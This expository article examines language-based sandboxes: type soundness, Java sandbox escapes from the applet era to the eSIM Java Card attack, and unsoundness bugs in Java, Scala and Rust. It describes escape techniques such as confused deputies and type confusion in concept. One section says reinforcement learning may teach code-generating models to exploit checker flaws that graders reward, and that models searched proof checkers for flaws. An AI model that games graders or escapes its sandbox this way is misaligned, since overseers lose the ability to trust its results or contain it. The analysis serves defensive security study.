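# Language sandboxes under optimization pressure from code-generating models

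## What a language sandbox promises and how the promise can fail

A language sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as trusted code, separated only by the rules of a programming language and its runtime, the software that executes the program. Web browsers in the 1990s used this approach to run Java applets, which were small programs delivered with web pages. Plug-in systems and services that run other people's code have used it since, as do some newer systems in which an AI agent writes code and immediately runs it.

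The more common way to confine a program relies on hardware. The operating system gives each process its own region of memory, the processor blocks any access outside it, and a program can access a file only by calling the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, through fixed entry points. *Computer Security from a Programming Language and Static Analysis Perspective* (Leroy, 2003) describes the alternative, in which all code shares one memory space and strong typing, instead of hardware, keeps untrusted code from accessing anything the host did not give it.

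Speed is one reason to rely on a language for isolation. In *safeL4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 379 processor cycles for a single access to a protected object in seL4, a kernel that relies on hardware isolation. Switching the processor between modes took 139 of those cycles. In their own kernel, which relies on the Rust language instead, a request from one confined component to another is an ordinary function call, and communication ran 7.8 to 22.3 times as fast as in seL4. A language can also protect something as small as one field of one object, whereas an operating system protects files and processes.

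A language sandbox's security depends entirely on its rules and the software that applies them. The risk this creates depends largely on who writes the untrusted code. Language models write more and more of it, and they may look for flaws on purpose or gradually learn to use them during training.

### One program that wants a file

Suppose a note-keeping service lets users add their own small programs. The service, called the host here, keeps the notes in one folder and its passwords in another. A user's program needs to read notes, so the host passes it an object called `notes`, with a method that opens files in the notes folder. The program's author also wants to read the password file.

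The host may represent an open file as a number, such as 7. So the program first tries to pass its own 7 to the `read` function as if it were an open file. The type checker, which examines the program before it runs, rejects this because `read` accepts only values of type File and 7 is an integer. Only the host's own code can turn an integer into a File. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, use file numbers to explain this technique, which they call type abstraction.

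To open anything, the `notes` object must hold something more powerful than itself, perhaps a handle on the whole disk. The program tries to read that handle directly, but the host declared the field private, and the checker rejects any outside code that mentions a private field. The program can still call the object's methods. Guessing the handle's memory address also fails, because the language has no way to turn a number into a pointer.

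Next the program looks for a general function that opens any file by its path. Most standard libraries have one, but this host has left it out, so the program has no name to call. WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers and servers run, takes this restriction furthest. WASI is the standard interface between WebAssembly and the outside world, and its *Security* page explains that a module starts with no access to anything and can do only what its host grants. In such a system `notes` is a capability, a value that a program cannot forge and must hold to perform some action.

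The remaining route is to call the method on `notes`, as the program is allowed to do, but with a path that leads out of the notes folder and into the other one. The call passes the type checker because the method takes a string and the path is a string, so the method has to inspect the path at run time and refuse the call. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for code written by AI agents. The checker controls which code holds a file-system capability, and a run-time check rejects paths outside the folder that the capability covers. The runtime also makes other checks, such as comparing a position in an array with the array's length. Most type checkers accept any integer as a position, so without this check a program could read past the end of the array into the host's memory, including any passwords there.

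### Soundness

All of this assumes that a program the checker accepts treats integers as integers and files as files when it runs. This property, called soundness, means that every program the checker accepts behaves as the checker's rules guarantee.

The standard proof goes through two lemmas. Write $\vdash e : \tau$ for "the rules give program $e$ the type $\tau$", and $e \to e'$ for "one step of execution turns $e$ into $e'$". Weirich (2025), in *Programming Languages*, proves both lemmas for a tiny language of numbers and functions. Preservation means that taking a step never changes a program's type:

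$$\text{if } \vdash e : \tau \text{ and } e \to e', \text{ then } \vdash e' : \tau$$

Progress means that a well-typed program has either finished, leaving a value, or can take another step:

$$\text{if } \vdash e : \tau, \text{ then } e \text{ is a value or } e \to e' \text{ for some } e'$$

A program is stuck if it has not finished but cannot take another step. For example, a program that tries to apply the number 2 to 5, as though 2 were a function, is stuck because no rule gives that a meaning. Progress guarantees that a well-typed program is not stuck. Preservation guarantees that the program is still well typed after each step, so progress applies again. Together, they guarantee that a well-typed program never gets stuck, although it may loop forever.

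In theory, a stuck program stops, but a real processor keeps going unless a check prevents it. It treats the bits of the number 2 as the address of some code and tries to run whatever is there. This is type confusion, a state in which the runtime treats a value of one type as if it had another. It is one of the worst failures a sandbox can have. If the user's program can make the runtime treat an integer as a File, the private field and the missing function no longer restrict the program, because both barriers depend on the same typing rules.

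But neither lemma mentions files. Even if the language is sound, the host still has to hand out the right objects and leave no other path to the disk. Odersky and colleagues list this as a separate requirement, "capability completeness". Capabilities must govern every effect that matters for safety, except those the host can contain at run time.

### Why a proof about a language does not cover its compiler

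Weirich's language has four kinds of expression, whereas Java has null references, generic types, exceptions, threads and much more. A proof about a small model does not show how the features the model leaves out would interact with the ones it keeps.

Even if someone proved the full language sound, the theorem would cover only the language's rules, not the compiled code that the machine runs. The type checker is a program and may implement those rules incorrectly. As Leroy points out, a compiler bug can also introduce a type violation after type checking. Ruling that out would require a proof that every stage of compilation preserves types. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) estimates that this would take several years' work for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. CompCert compiles a program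 in 20 passes through 9 intermediate languages, and each language would need a type system and each pass a proof.

The trusted base is all the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the checker, compiler, runtime and privileged libraries. Researchers disagree somewhat about how big it has to be. Xu and colleagues find that language-based isolation makes it much larger than hardware isolation does. They counted about 49,000 lines of code linked into the kernel of Theseus, an experimental operating system written in Rust, not including the compiler, which is also part of the trusted base. A quarter of a century earlier, Schneider and colleagues expected a trusted base of "only modest size".

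They had in mind a different design, in which an untrusted compiler produces code together with evidence that the code is safe, and a small separate program checks the evidence. The smallest such checker they cite was about six pages of C. Java works partly this way, since its runtime verifies compiled code regardless of which compiler produced it. Rust checks the source code and then relies on its compiler to translate it correctly, so the larger estimate applies to Rust. Even in Java, an interpreter or a second compiler still has to run the verified code or translate it into machine instructions, and nobody checks that interpreter or compiler this way.

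### Four ways the promise fails

Sometimes the rules are wrong. If they let a list of cats be used as a list of animals, a program can add a dog to it, and code that expects a cat will later get the dog. Designers know this mistake well, but they miss subtler ones. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) showed that for twelve years the rules of both languages had allowed a program to pass off a value of any type as any other. Researchers had proved several models of Java sound in the meantime, but the models that covered the relevant features left out null, the empty reference, which the flaw depends on. The damage was small because the Java runtime makes its own checks and caught the mismatch. Kotlin's designers treated null more carefully and so avoided this flaw, but *Kotlin's Type System is (Also) Unsound* (2024) reports a different one.

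In other cases the rules are right but the software applies them wrongly. For example, a compiler may delete an array bounds check because its analysis wrongly rules out an index that is too large. Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, studied 30 reports that the official Rust compiler had accepted programs it should have rejected. Eleven of the flaws could lead to memory errors, while seventeen only made the compiler inconsistent, accepting one program and rejecting a nearly identical one. Not every unsoundness bug is therefore a way out of a sandbox, and a count of such bugs alone overstates the danger.

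Third, the checker may work perfectly while the host gives the program a way around it. One way is reflection, a program's ability to look up and use classes, fields and functions by name while it runs. A program barred from accessing a private field directly can pass the field's name to the runtime as text and get the field back. Java has a method that switches off the usual access rules for reflection, as an article on JVM Advent explains. Oracle's *integrity by default* (2023) slides warn that any library four levels deep in a program's dependencies could use this method to break a guarantee that the program's author thought secure.

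Two other features have the same effect. An escape hatch, such as an unchecked cast or one of Rust's "unsafe" blocks, lets the programmer suspend the language's checks. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) quotes Rust's official promise, which covers only safe code; in unsafe code, the programmer has to uphold it. A foreign function interface (FFI) lets a program call code in another language, often C, and the first language does not check that code at all. Real programs need these features, but a sandbox has to take them away from untrusted code, which is why Xu and colleagues require everything inside their confined components to be safe Rust.

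Letting untrusted code call a privileged library can be just as dangerous. Leroy gives the example of an applet that may draw text on the screen but may not read files. Drawing text requires reading a font file, so the library needs a privilege that the applet lacks. If the applet can make the library read some other file, the library becomes a confused deputy, which is trusted code that uses its privileges on behalf of untrusted code that has manipulated it.

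Finally, a program may cause harm that the language never promised to prevent. A well-typed program can fill all the memory or loop forever. It can also leak a secret bit by running slowly when the bit is 1 and fast when it is 0, and Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude such timing channels from what their system prevents. Schneider and colleagues show that a monitor which watches a program and halts it at the first violation cannot enforce a policy like "nobody waits forever", because there is no moment at which the violation has already happened. A fixed limit on time or memory is enforceable, but the host has to add it separately. Leroy describes a physical attack that no type system covers, in which someone with a smart card and a good laboratory disturbs the card's power supply so that the chip skips a security check.

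### Accident, deliberate search and training pressure

Ordinary programmers meet these flaws rarely and by accident. In the Rust study, an average of 1,291 days, about three and a half years, passed between the release that introduced a flaw and the first report of it. Sim and colleagues explain the delay by the odd combinations of features that such flaws tend to require, which people seldom write, and by the lack of symptoms, since the program compiles and nothing looks wrong. *Bonsai* (2017), which describes a tool for finding unsoundness automatically, adds that programs that expose these flaws are rare even among those a checker accepts. A programmer who does write one will most likely see a puzzling crash, and is very unlikely to open a protected file, such as the password file, by accident.

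When a person or a model deliberately searches for flaws, we can infer little about how long the search will take from how often a flaw turns up in everyday code. Leroy repeats an old description of computer security as "programming Satan's computer", where the designer has to assume that an opponent will exploit every weakness. WebAssembly's designers had both accidents and deliberate attacks in mind when they set out to protect users from "buggy or malicious modules", as its *Security* page puts it. A capable model makes deliberate search easier because it can try variations for days and needs only one success. In 2026, AI models searched in this way for flaws in proof checkers, the programs that verify mathematical proofs.

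Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in a checker even if nobody intends it to. The model writes many programs, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on the checker's verdict, training also reinforces programs that the checker wrongly accepts, since they score as well as those it rightly accepts and may be easier to write.

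How soon a flaw is triggered depends on how many programs are run and how they are chosen. Suppose one program in ten million triggers a certain flaw. A firm that writes ten thousand programs a year would trigger it about once in a thousand years. A training run that samples ten million programs would trigger it about once, and if that program earns a higher reward, the model becomes slightly more likely to trigger the flaw again. The one-in-ten-million rate hardly matters for a deliberate search, because it doesn't use typical programs.

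Unlike a searcher, training strengthens only behavior that raises the score. A flaw that exposes the password file doesn't help a model graded on how fast its programs sort a list, unless the expected answers are stored in the same place. The effect of a single chance success may also be too weak to last through the rest of training. But the flaw's obscurity protects much less against either training or a searcher than it does against the note-keeping service's ordinary users. A compiler team that ranks bugs by how many users they affect will put such a flaw near the bottom of its list, which is sensible only as long as ordinary programmers write the code.

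## The Java sandbox, 1995 to 2025

In the mid-1990s web browsers began to run Java applets as soon as a user opened a page, so anyone with a website could run code on a visitor's computer. Sun Microsystems, Java's developer, relied on the language and its runtime to keep that code away from the visitor's files. Over the next two decades attackers and security researchers found dozens of ways to escape this sandbox. They published many of them, so it is possible to see which parts failed.

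### How the runtime checked an applet's code

Browsers downloaded applets as compiled class files containing bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor that the Java runtime simulates. The browser could not distinguish bytecode produced by an ordinary compiler from bytecode written by hand to break the rules of the language. The runtime therefore checked every class file from outside with a bytecode verifier. Yellin's *Low Level Security in Java* described the verifier in 1995.

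The verifier makes four passes. The first checks that the file is in class-file format, with nothing missing or left over. The second checks the declarations, for instance to confirm that the class does not extend a final class. The third and hardest pass examines the instructions of every method. The fourth happens while the program runs. When an instruction first uses a field or method of another class, the runtime checks that the field or method exists and that the calling code may access it. The runtime enforces private fields during this pass.

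In the third pass, the verifier works out what type of value each storage slot will hold at each instruction, without running the program. It starts from the types of the method's parameters and simulates the instructions on types instead of values. If one arm of a branch puts an integer in a slot and the other puts a File there, the verifier marks the slot as unusable where the arms meet, because the slot could hold either. It rejects the method if a later instruction reads that slot. If the arms leave two different types of object in the slot, the verifier records only their nearest common ancestor type. Whenever a merge changes the types recorded for an instruction, the verifier goes over that instruction again, and it stops when nothing changes.

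Verification also made programs faster, because the interpreter could skip checks that the verifier had already made. Values in the slots carry no type label, and an instruction that negates an integer runs without checking that the value is an integer. If the verifier makes a mistake, no later check catches it. Sun was confident at the time. Yellin wrote that Java's type system "has no loopholes", and *HotJava(tm)*, a description of security in Sun's browser, told readers they could trust that "a private variable really is private".

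Class loaders, which find code and bring it into the runtime, kept programs from different places apart. The bootstrap class loader loaded Java's own library, which the runtime trusted completely. An applet was loaded by another loader with its own set of names, so an applet's class called File was a different type from the library's File. The runtime had to track this difference everywhere, and early versions did not. *Java is not type-safe* (1997) described how classes from different loaders could break type safety. According to an article on the programming website Artima, a program could make an early runtime treat an object of one class as an object of another with the same name. The second edition of the Java virtual machine specification added rules to prevent this.

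### Permission checks and the call stack

Type checking protects the objects that a program should not touch, but it does not stop an applet from calling a library method to open a file. In Java 1.0, library methods that used files or the network first checked with an object called the Security Manager, which allowed requests from local code and refused those from applets. This was manageable because the library had only eight packages, according to *JEP 411* (2021), a formal change proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java.

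The library grew quickly, and dividing code into trusted and untrusted soon became too crude. Java 1.2 introduced protection domains, which are groups of classes with the same permissions, such as permission to read the files in one folder.

A program's permissions then depended on the call stack, which is the runtime's record of calls that have started but not yet finished. If an applet calls a library method and that method calls another, all three are on the stack. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* gives the rule that a program may do only what every domain on the stack may do. Number the calls from 1, the oldest, to $n$, the newest, and write $P_i$ for the permissions of the domain that call $i$ belongs to. The permissions in force are then

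$$P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

An applet gains no extra permissions by calling the library's file-opening method, because the check allows only the permissions shared by all code on the call stack, including the applet. It also gains none when the library calls it, for example to redraw its window.

But the rule on its own is too strict, because it would keep the library from reading the font file it needs to draw an applet's text. Java's answer was a method called `doPrivileged`, with which trusted code vouches for what it is about to do. If call $k$ uses it, the runtime ignores all the earlier calls:

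$$P = P_k \cap P_{k+1} \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

The applet's call came before call $k$, so the permission check ignores it and the library can read the font. The programmer who writes `doPrivileged` must make sure that no applet can misuse the privileged code, because the runtime cannot check this.

*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) reports that over 1,000 methods in the Java library had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to raise their own. The method that returns the local time was one of them, because it has to read a time-zone file. A mistake in any of these methods could let code escape the sandbox, and the type checker would not detect it.

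### The attacks of the 1990s

The first flaws were mostly in the runtime. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach examined Sun's HotJava browser and Netscape's browser and found many flaws. Some were programming errors, and others came from differences between the Java language and bytecode. *Securing Java*, a 1999 book by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten, lists sixteen serious problems from February 1996 to July 1998 in its section "A Chronology of Problems". Going by its descriptions, at least nine were in the verifier, the interpreter, the class loader or the core of the virtual machine. Another section, "You're Not My Type", calls type confusion the most common kind of serious security problem in Java.

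One of the sixteen entries is an early case of automated search. In 1997 a group at the University of Washington wrote its own verifier and compared it with commercial ones on millions of class files, which a program generated by altering existing files. The comparison exposed 27 errors in the commercial verifiers. Only one seemed serious enough for an immediate patch, and Sun played down the rest. Two months later the group built an attack that could read private encryption keys from the memory of Netscape's browser. Random variation was enough to find errors in commercial verifiers, but people still had to turn an error into an attack.

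The book also warns against taking a quiet period as a sign of safety. About six months passed in late 1996 without a major new flaw, and some of Java's advocates began to claim that none were left. More flaws turned up once Sun released the next version of Java.

### What 61 exploits had in common

In 2016, *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* provided much better evidence of how programs got out of the sandbox. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the system should prevent. They tested each one in isolation, discarded those that failed and stripped the others down to the lines that mattered. Merging duplicates left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, usually by switching off the Security Manager. Three disclosed information, and two only made the system unusable.

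The researchers then broke each exploit into steps and grouped the steps under nine weaknesses. Most exploits combined several weaknesses, so the shares of exploits that used each one add up to far more than 100 percent.

| Weakness | What the exploits did | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | Used internal library classes that are closed to applets | 32 (52%) |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Loaded classes they had no right to load | 31 (51%) |
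| Definition of privileged classes | Added a class of their own with full permissions | 31 (51%) |
| Reflective access | Looked up hidden fields and methods by name | 28 (45%) |
| Confused deputies | Got trusted library code to make a call for them | 22 (36%) |
| Caller sensitivity | Used methods that check only their immediate caller | 22 (36%) |
| Method handles | Used a newer mechanism similar to reflection | 21 (34%) |
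| Serialization and type confusion | Rebuilt objects from doctored data, or passed off one type as another | 9 (15%) |
| Privileged code execution | Ran code that passed every permission check | 7 (11%) |

Caller-sensitive methods can turn a library class into a confused deputy. *JEP 176* (Rose, Thalinger and Chung, 2013) defines a caller-sensitive method as one whose behavior depends on the class that called it directly. For example, a method that finds a class by name searches only the classes visible to the applet when an applet calls it, but can also find the library's internal classes when a library class calls it.

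Suppose another library class has a method that calls any method it is given. Its programmer meant it for a harmless purpose and didn't consider permissions. The applet passes this method the one that finds classes. The immediate caller is now the trusted library class, so the applet gets back an internal class that it could not have obtained itself. Nobody used `doPrivileged`, so a check of the whole stack would have found the applet, but the caller-sensitive method checked only its immediate caller.

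Java's developers themselves had trouble identifying a method's real caller. When a program calls a method through reflection, the immediate caller is part of the reflection machinery, which the runtime must skip to find the real one. According to Rose and colleagues, the runtime did this using a "brittle", hand-maintained list of caller-sensitive methods. Java 8 replaced the list with a label on each such method. In four of the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied, the runtime had wrongly treated one of its own helpers as the caller.

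More than twenty exploits depended on privileges that library code passed on without its programmer realizing it. Only four used library code that explicitly raised its permissions and then ran something the attacker had supplied. Three more arranged for a library thread to run the attacker's code later, when no untrusted call was left on the stack and the intersection of the callers' permissions therefore included every permission. Holzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit privileges are easier to control, although they ask for further study before anyone relies on that conclusion.

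The Java library protected its internal classes only by making them hard to get, so an exploit that obtained one could usually use it without further checks. Capabilities work in a similar way, but a capability system is supposed to control every way of obtaining one, and Java had too many ways to control them all. In 22 exploits, the attacker used an internal class to define a new class with full permissions, which could then turn off the Security Manager. Java's developers responded by closing more packages to applets. The first release of Java 7 had four restricted packages, and the Java 8 release current in 2016 had 47. Holzinger and colleagues call this growth "a dangerous trend" and would have preferred proper permission checks inside the classes.

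Only four of the 61 exploits involved type confusion. In a typical case, the attacker wrote a class that resembled a library class but declared the private fields public, then got the runtime to treat one as the other. Five other exploits in the same row of the table used only serialization, which turns an object into data and later rebuilds it. An attacker who alters the data can get an object in a state that no ordinary program could have produced.

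The other 57 exploits did not need type confusion. Most would have worked even if Java's type system had been proven sound, because they called methods that the rules allowed them to call, and privileged library code then performed the restricted operations. For anyone who wants to confine code with a language, the study's most useful result is probably that privileged libraries and reflection need at least as much attention as the type checker.

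### How far the sample can be trusted

These proportions may not hold for Java exploits in general. Of the 87 exploits, 52 came from one research company, Security Explorations. A team that has found one confused deputy knows how to look for others, so the table partly reflects that team's expertise. The known flaws in the sample also date only from 2003 to 2013, and most of the exploits that worked were for Java 6 and Java 7. The sample therefore leaves out the 1990s, when type confusion was the usual problem.

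The growth of the library probably explains part of the change since then. The verifier's job is fixed, and years of attacks had exposed its worst errors. Meanwhile the library gained thousands of methods, any of which could interact badly with others. A searcher will use whichever flaws are easiest to find, and by 2003 those may have been in the library. If so, the low count for type confusion is weak evidence of how many such flaws remained in the runtime.

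Security Explorations' large share also shows how much a deliberate search can find. The company says in *eSIM security* that it has reported 127 issues to Oracle, which took over Java from Sun. Holzinger and colleagues describe patches that closed one hole without removing its cause, so attackers could use a similar flaw instead. With minor changes, a 2013 exploit for Java 7 still worked on a 2016 release of Java 8.

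*Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker, Maass and colleagues, 2015) examined how ordinary open-source programs used the Security Manager and found that they did not need all the freedom it gave them. The researchers added two rules to the runtime, one restricting changes to the Security Manager and one restricting how code could gain privileges. The rules stopped ten known applet attacks without breaking the ordinary programs. That is a good result for such a small change, but the attacks predated the rules, so the test could not show how long someone who knew about the rules would need to get around them.

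### Why OpenJDK gave up the Security Manager

Java's developers eventually removed the sandbox instead of repairing it. Java 17, released in 2021, marked the Security Manager for removal under JEP 411. Applets were nearly gone by then. Java 9 had deprecated them in 2017, and Oracle had dropped the browser plug-in a year later.

OpenJDK gave several reasons for deprecating the Security Manager, mostly the effort it demanded and how little it was used. A developer who only wanted to limit which folder a program could read also had to list every other permission the program needed, because there was no way to grant everything except one permission. It was not enough for library authors to document the permissions their code needed, because the stack rule required every application that called it to have the same permissions. The checks were slow, so the Security Manager was off by default. It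 also could not address 19 of the 25 kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous.

Three years later, Mullan and Buckley reported that hardly anyone had discussed the warnings that Java 17 printed. Of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager, most gave all permissions to all their code, which defeated its purpose. Mullan (2024) announced in *Integrated* on 12 November that the change disabling it was now part of Java's source code. Users cannot enable it in version 24 or later of the Java Development Kit (JDK). Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* explains that trying to enable it at startup makes the runtime report an error and exit, while a program that tries to install one as it runs only gets an exception. Version 26 removed the applet interface, according to release notes from Azul, a company that distributes Java.

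OpenJDK now recommends containers, virtual machines and operating-system restrictions for untrusted code. The maintainers of the best-known language sandbox are therefore advising others to put the barrier outside the language. This is weaker evidence against language sandboxes than it may seem, because the proposals spend far more space on maintenance and low adoption than on escapes, and a sandbox that nobody configures properly could be abandoned even if it were secure. Still, the huge number of methods that made the Security Manager hard to maintain also gave attackers many places to look for escapes.

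Peter Firmstone, an Australian developer, objected to the removal in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. He points out that most Java programs include third-party libraries. With the Security Manager, a developer could stop a library from opening network connections while the rest of the program kept its access. Without the Security Manager, every library has all the permissions of the process, and so does an attacker who exploits a flaw in any of them. Firmstone answers the complaints about speed and effort with a faster replacement for Java's permission-policy code and a tool that records which permissions a program uses.

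He is right that a container around the whole process cannot separate a library from the program that uses it. But his argument is mainly about limiting damage from libraries that are careless or have ordinary flaws. He concedes that serialization and XML parsers broke the original sandbox for untrusted code. Permissions may therefore have been worth keeping as a second line of defense, even though they failed against programs written to escape.

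### Java Card in eSIM chips

Applets disappeared from browsers, but small Java programs from different sources still share chips in phones and bank cards. These programs run on Java Card, a reduced version of Java. An eSIM chip, for example, stores mobile subscriptions as software packages called profiles, which can contain Java Card programs. The chip's runtime has to prevent these programs from accessing each other's data or the chip's secret keys.

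On 9 July 2025 Security Explorations, the company behind most of the Holzinger sample, published *eSIM security research (GSMA eUICC compromise and certificate theft)* (2025). It had installed a hostile Java Card program on an eSIM chip from the manufacturer Kigen and used type confusion to break out of the sandbox. The program could then read the chip's memory, including the private key that identifies the chip to mobile operators. The company used that key to download profiles it had bought from several operators, and it could read their contents. The hardware had passed a formal security certification.

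Kigen and Security Explorations disagree about what went wrong. Kigen's *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) blames a standard phone-testing profile that contained publicly known keys for installing programs, and says an attacker also needed physical access to the chip. Security Explorations replies that the keys only allowed its program onto the chip and that the flaw in the runtime let the program escape the sandbox. It also simulated an installation by text message and argues that someone with the keys might not need physical access.

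This attack required both the keys and the flaw. The flaw matters more for judging a sandbox, since a sandbox exists to contain hostile code after it has arrived. In *Preventing misuse of an eUICC Profile and installation of malicious Java Card* (2025), the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, says that the problem arose because the keys were known. It also notes that nobody had verified the program's bytecode, which is why the program could exploit a weakness in the underlying platform.

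The browser's runtime both verified and ran programs, but Java Card programs are supposed to be verified before they reach the chip, which then runs what it receives. Kigen's runtime did have some type checks of its own, for almost all of about 180 bytecode instructions. According to Security Explorations, those checks failed in more than 100 places, partly because they did not follow the different paths through a program. A proper verifier follows those paths, and Yellin had described how to do so thirty years earlier.

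The company had also reported the same kind of type confusion in Oracle's Java Card software in 2019. It says Oracle called the reports "security concerns" and said that Oracle's production software was not affected. Kigen told the company that it had written its runtime from scratch without knowing about those reports, though it accepted that similarities to Oracle's version might have crept in. The case fits the idea that searchers look where protection is weakest, which on a chip that runs unverified bytecode was again the type system.

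Kigen has since distributed a patch that hardens the runtime and blocks program installation under test profiles. According to its bulletin, installation is blocked because there is "currently no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification". The GSMA also changed the test profile's specification. Security Explorations, which had 25 years of experience attacking Java, had taken about eight months to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack.

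## Type-soundness bug reports in Java, Scala and Rust

Attackers who escaped the Java sandbox between 2003 and 2013 seldom used type confusion. For most of that time, though, the type rules of both Java and Scala, which usually runs on the Java runtime, had a flaw that allowed it. The flaw did little harm because the runtime repeated the check that the rules got wrong. Rust compiles directly to machine code, so no such second check catches its soundness flaws.

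### Null in place of evidence

Java 5 introduced generic types in 2004. A generic class takes other types as parameters, so a `List<String>` holds strings and a `List<Integer>` holds integers. A class can also restrict its parameters. For example, a class with parameters A and B can require B to be a subtype of A, meaning every B is also an A, as every integer is a number.

An object of that class is a kind of evidence, because nobody could have created it unless its B really was a subtype of its A. Java's type checker relies on this. When a program uses such an object without saying exactly what B is, the checker calls the unknown type X and assumes whatever must be true of X for the object to exist. Suppose the program declares that X is a supertype of some type T, and the class requires X to be a subtype of U. Writing $<:$ for "is a subtype of", the checker can reason that

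$$T <: X \ \text{ and } \ X <: U, \ \text{ so } \ T <: U$$

and it lets the program use a T wherever it needs a U. That is correct as long as the object exists.

Amin and Tate applied this to unrelated types, such as Integer and String. No object can then meet both conditions, but null is a valid value of every object type in Java, so a program can supply null in place of the evidence. The checker then accepts every Integer as a String without a cast, which is an explicit request to treat a value as another type. In Scala, an object can have a type as a member, with upper and lower bounds, and null can stand in for an object whose bounds contradict each other.

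### Type erasure as a second line of defense

Amin and Tate's Java program passes the type checker but stops with an error when it runs. The Java compiler erases generic types, so a `List<String>` is just a list of objects at run time. Wherever the program takes a string out of the list, the compiler inserts a cast that checks the object's class at run time, and the integer fails that check.

*Java is Unsound*, Tate's version of the finding for working programmers, attributes this to "good luck". Sun wanted code from before 2004 to keep working alongside generic code, and the casts catch old code that has put the wrong kind of object in a list. A program with no old code shouldn't need them. Tate argues that if Sun had built generics into the runtime instead, he could have passed off any object as an array of integers, accessed the raw bytes of other objects and used them to run his own code.

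A faulty compiler can't easily remove this protection by leaving out the cast. In reply to a reader, Tate explains that the compiled code must also be well typed, and that the runtime won't execute code that assigns an unchecked object to a string variable. The bytecode verifier, which Sun built for applets, enforces this rule.

However, erasure protects only the type distinctions that remain at runtime. The runtime can distinguish an integer from a string, but not a list of integers from a list of strings until an element is read. A sandbox may depend on facts that exist only in the types, as Scala's safe mode for AI-written code does, and nothing checks those facts again after compilation.

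The Java team planned to fix the rules. The Scala team had found related holes that used more advanced features instead of null. It saw no principled way to close them all, and for the time being it relied on the runtime to catch the rare program they affected.

### Why the flaw went unnoticed for twelve years

Someone had in fact reported the Scala hole in 2008. The developers put it off, and nobody recognized that it mattered beyond Scala.

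Researchers had built at least eight formal models of Java by 2016. The earlier ones tried to cover a large part of the language, which was slow work, and researchers later cut Java down to Featherweight Java, a small core that was easy to extend and had no null. Its designers added generic types, other researchers later added the notation for unknown types, and each extension concentrated on proving its new feature sound. Nobody put null back, because it had seemed uninteresting from the start. Amin and Tate point out that computer-checked proofs would not have helped, because the existing proofs were correct for a language without null, in which the evidence always exists.

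An older model, ClassicJava, did include null, and Amin and Tate believe anyone who had extended it would have run into the problem. They concede this is hindsight, because the extra work would have had no obvious benefit. They also blame academic publishing, where every paper has the same page limit and a larger model takes more pages to present.

A tester could also easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the compilers' results. One release of Java's standard compiler accepted the program, while an early build of the next release and the compiler in the Eclipse programming tool rejected it. These two rejected it only because they happened to consider the constraints in a different order, and both accepted another program built on the same idea.

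Many programmers told Tate that nobody would write such code. He agreed, but answered that soundness is "a security guarantee, not a usability concern".

### What safe Rust promises

Tate closes by warning that designers of languages that don't run on the Java runtime "may not be so lucky". Rust is one such language. It has no Java-style null, so it avoids that hole, but it relies more on its type checker than Java does.

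Java's garbage collector keeps an object in memory for as long as anything refers to it. Rust has no garbage collector, so its compiler determines in advance when the program will free each piece of memory, and the type checker must ensure that no reference is used after that. Every reference therefore has a lifetime, the part of the program's run during which it is valid. If a function creates a number and returns a reference to it, the checker rejects the function, because the program would free the number's memory when the function ends.

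When the checker misses a lifetime error, a program can follow a reference to memory that it has already freed. By then the memory may hold a value of a different type, and the program will read that value as if it had the old type, which is type confusion.

Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan for repairing the type system, states Rust's promise that code without the keyword `unsafe` cannot violate memory safety or trigger undefined behavior, after which the program could do anything. The promise does not cover files. A participant in the forum thread *Question about "formal soundness"* pointed out that a perfectly type-safe program could still delete every file on the disk.

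### The lifetime flaw of 2015 and cve-rs

In May 2015, the month of Rust's first stable release, a developer reported that the compiler accepted programs written in safe Rust in which a reference outlived the value it pointed to (issue 25860 in the project's public tracker). The compiler infers how certain lifetimes must relate so that programmers don't have to write it out. In this case, it relied on an inferred relation without checking that it held.

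Developers have since fixed some forms of the flaw, but not all. Sim and colleagues included a later report of it in their study, and the program in that report still compiled under Rust 1.93.0, the newest version they tested.

The package cve-rs, named after the public catalog of security vulnerabilities (CVE), uses the flaw to produce several classic memory errors without any unsafe code. RustSec's *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025), an entry in the advisory database for Rust packages, calls it "a joke" that nobody should use and lists no patched version. One of the package's functions converts a value of any type into any other. Amin and Tate's programs could in principle do the same, but a runtime check in Java stopped them, and compiled Rust programs have no such check.

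The flaw has survived this long because simple fixes would also make the compiler reject a lot of harmless code. According to the Rust Project, a proper repair needs a more capable type checker, and the first step is to replace the trait solver. A trait is a set of functions that different types can implement differently. The solver works out which implementation applies (Alden, 2026, *Rust's next-generation trait solver*). Developers began an experimental replacement in 2015 but decided that it didn't suit the compiler, partly because its error messages were worse. They started again in 2023.

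*Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 21 August 2026) announced that Rust's daily test builds would use the new solver by default, and that its developers planned to move it into the stable version within months. The announcement describes the new solver as the largest single change to the compiler since the first release. The solver will not close the 2015 hole by itself. The project plans that repair for a later step with no year set, so the flaw will probably still be there in 2027.

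### How many soundness flaws are open

*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved* (2020) found more than 200 issues that Rust's developers had labeled unsound from 2014 to the end of 2020, and new ones were still arriving at a fairly steady rate. By March 2026 a participant in the formal-soundness thread counted 103 still open, some of them more than ten years old. The later figure is lower because it excludes closed issues.

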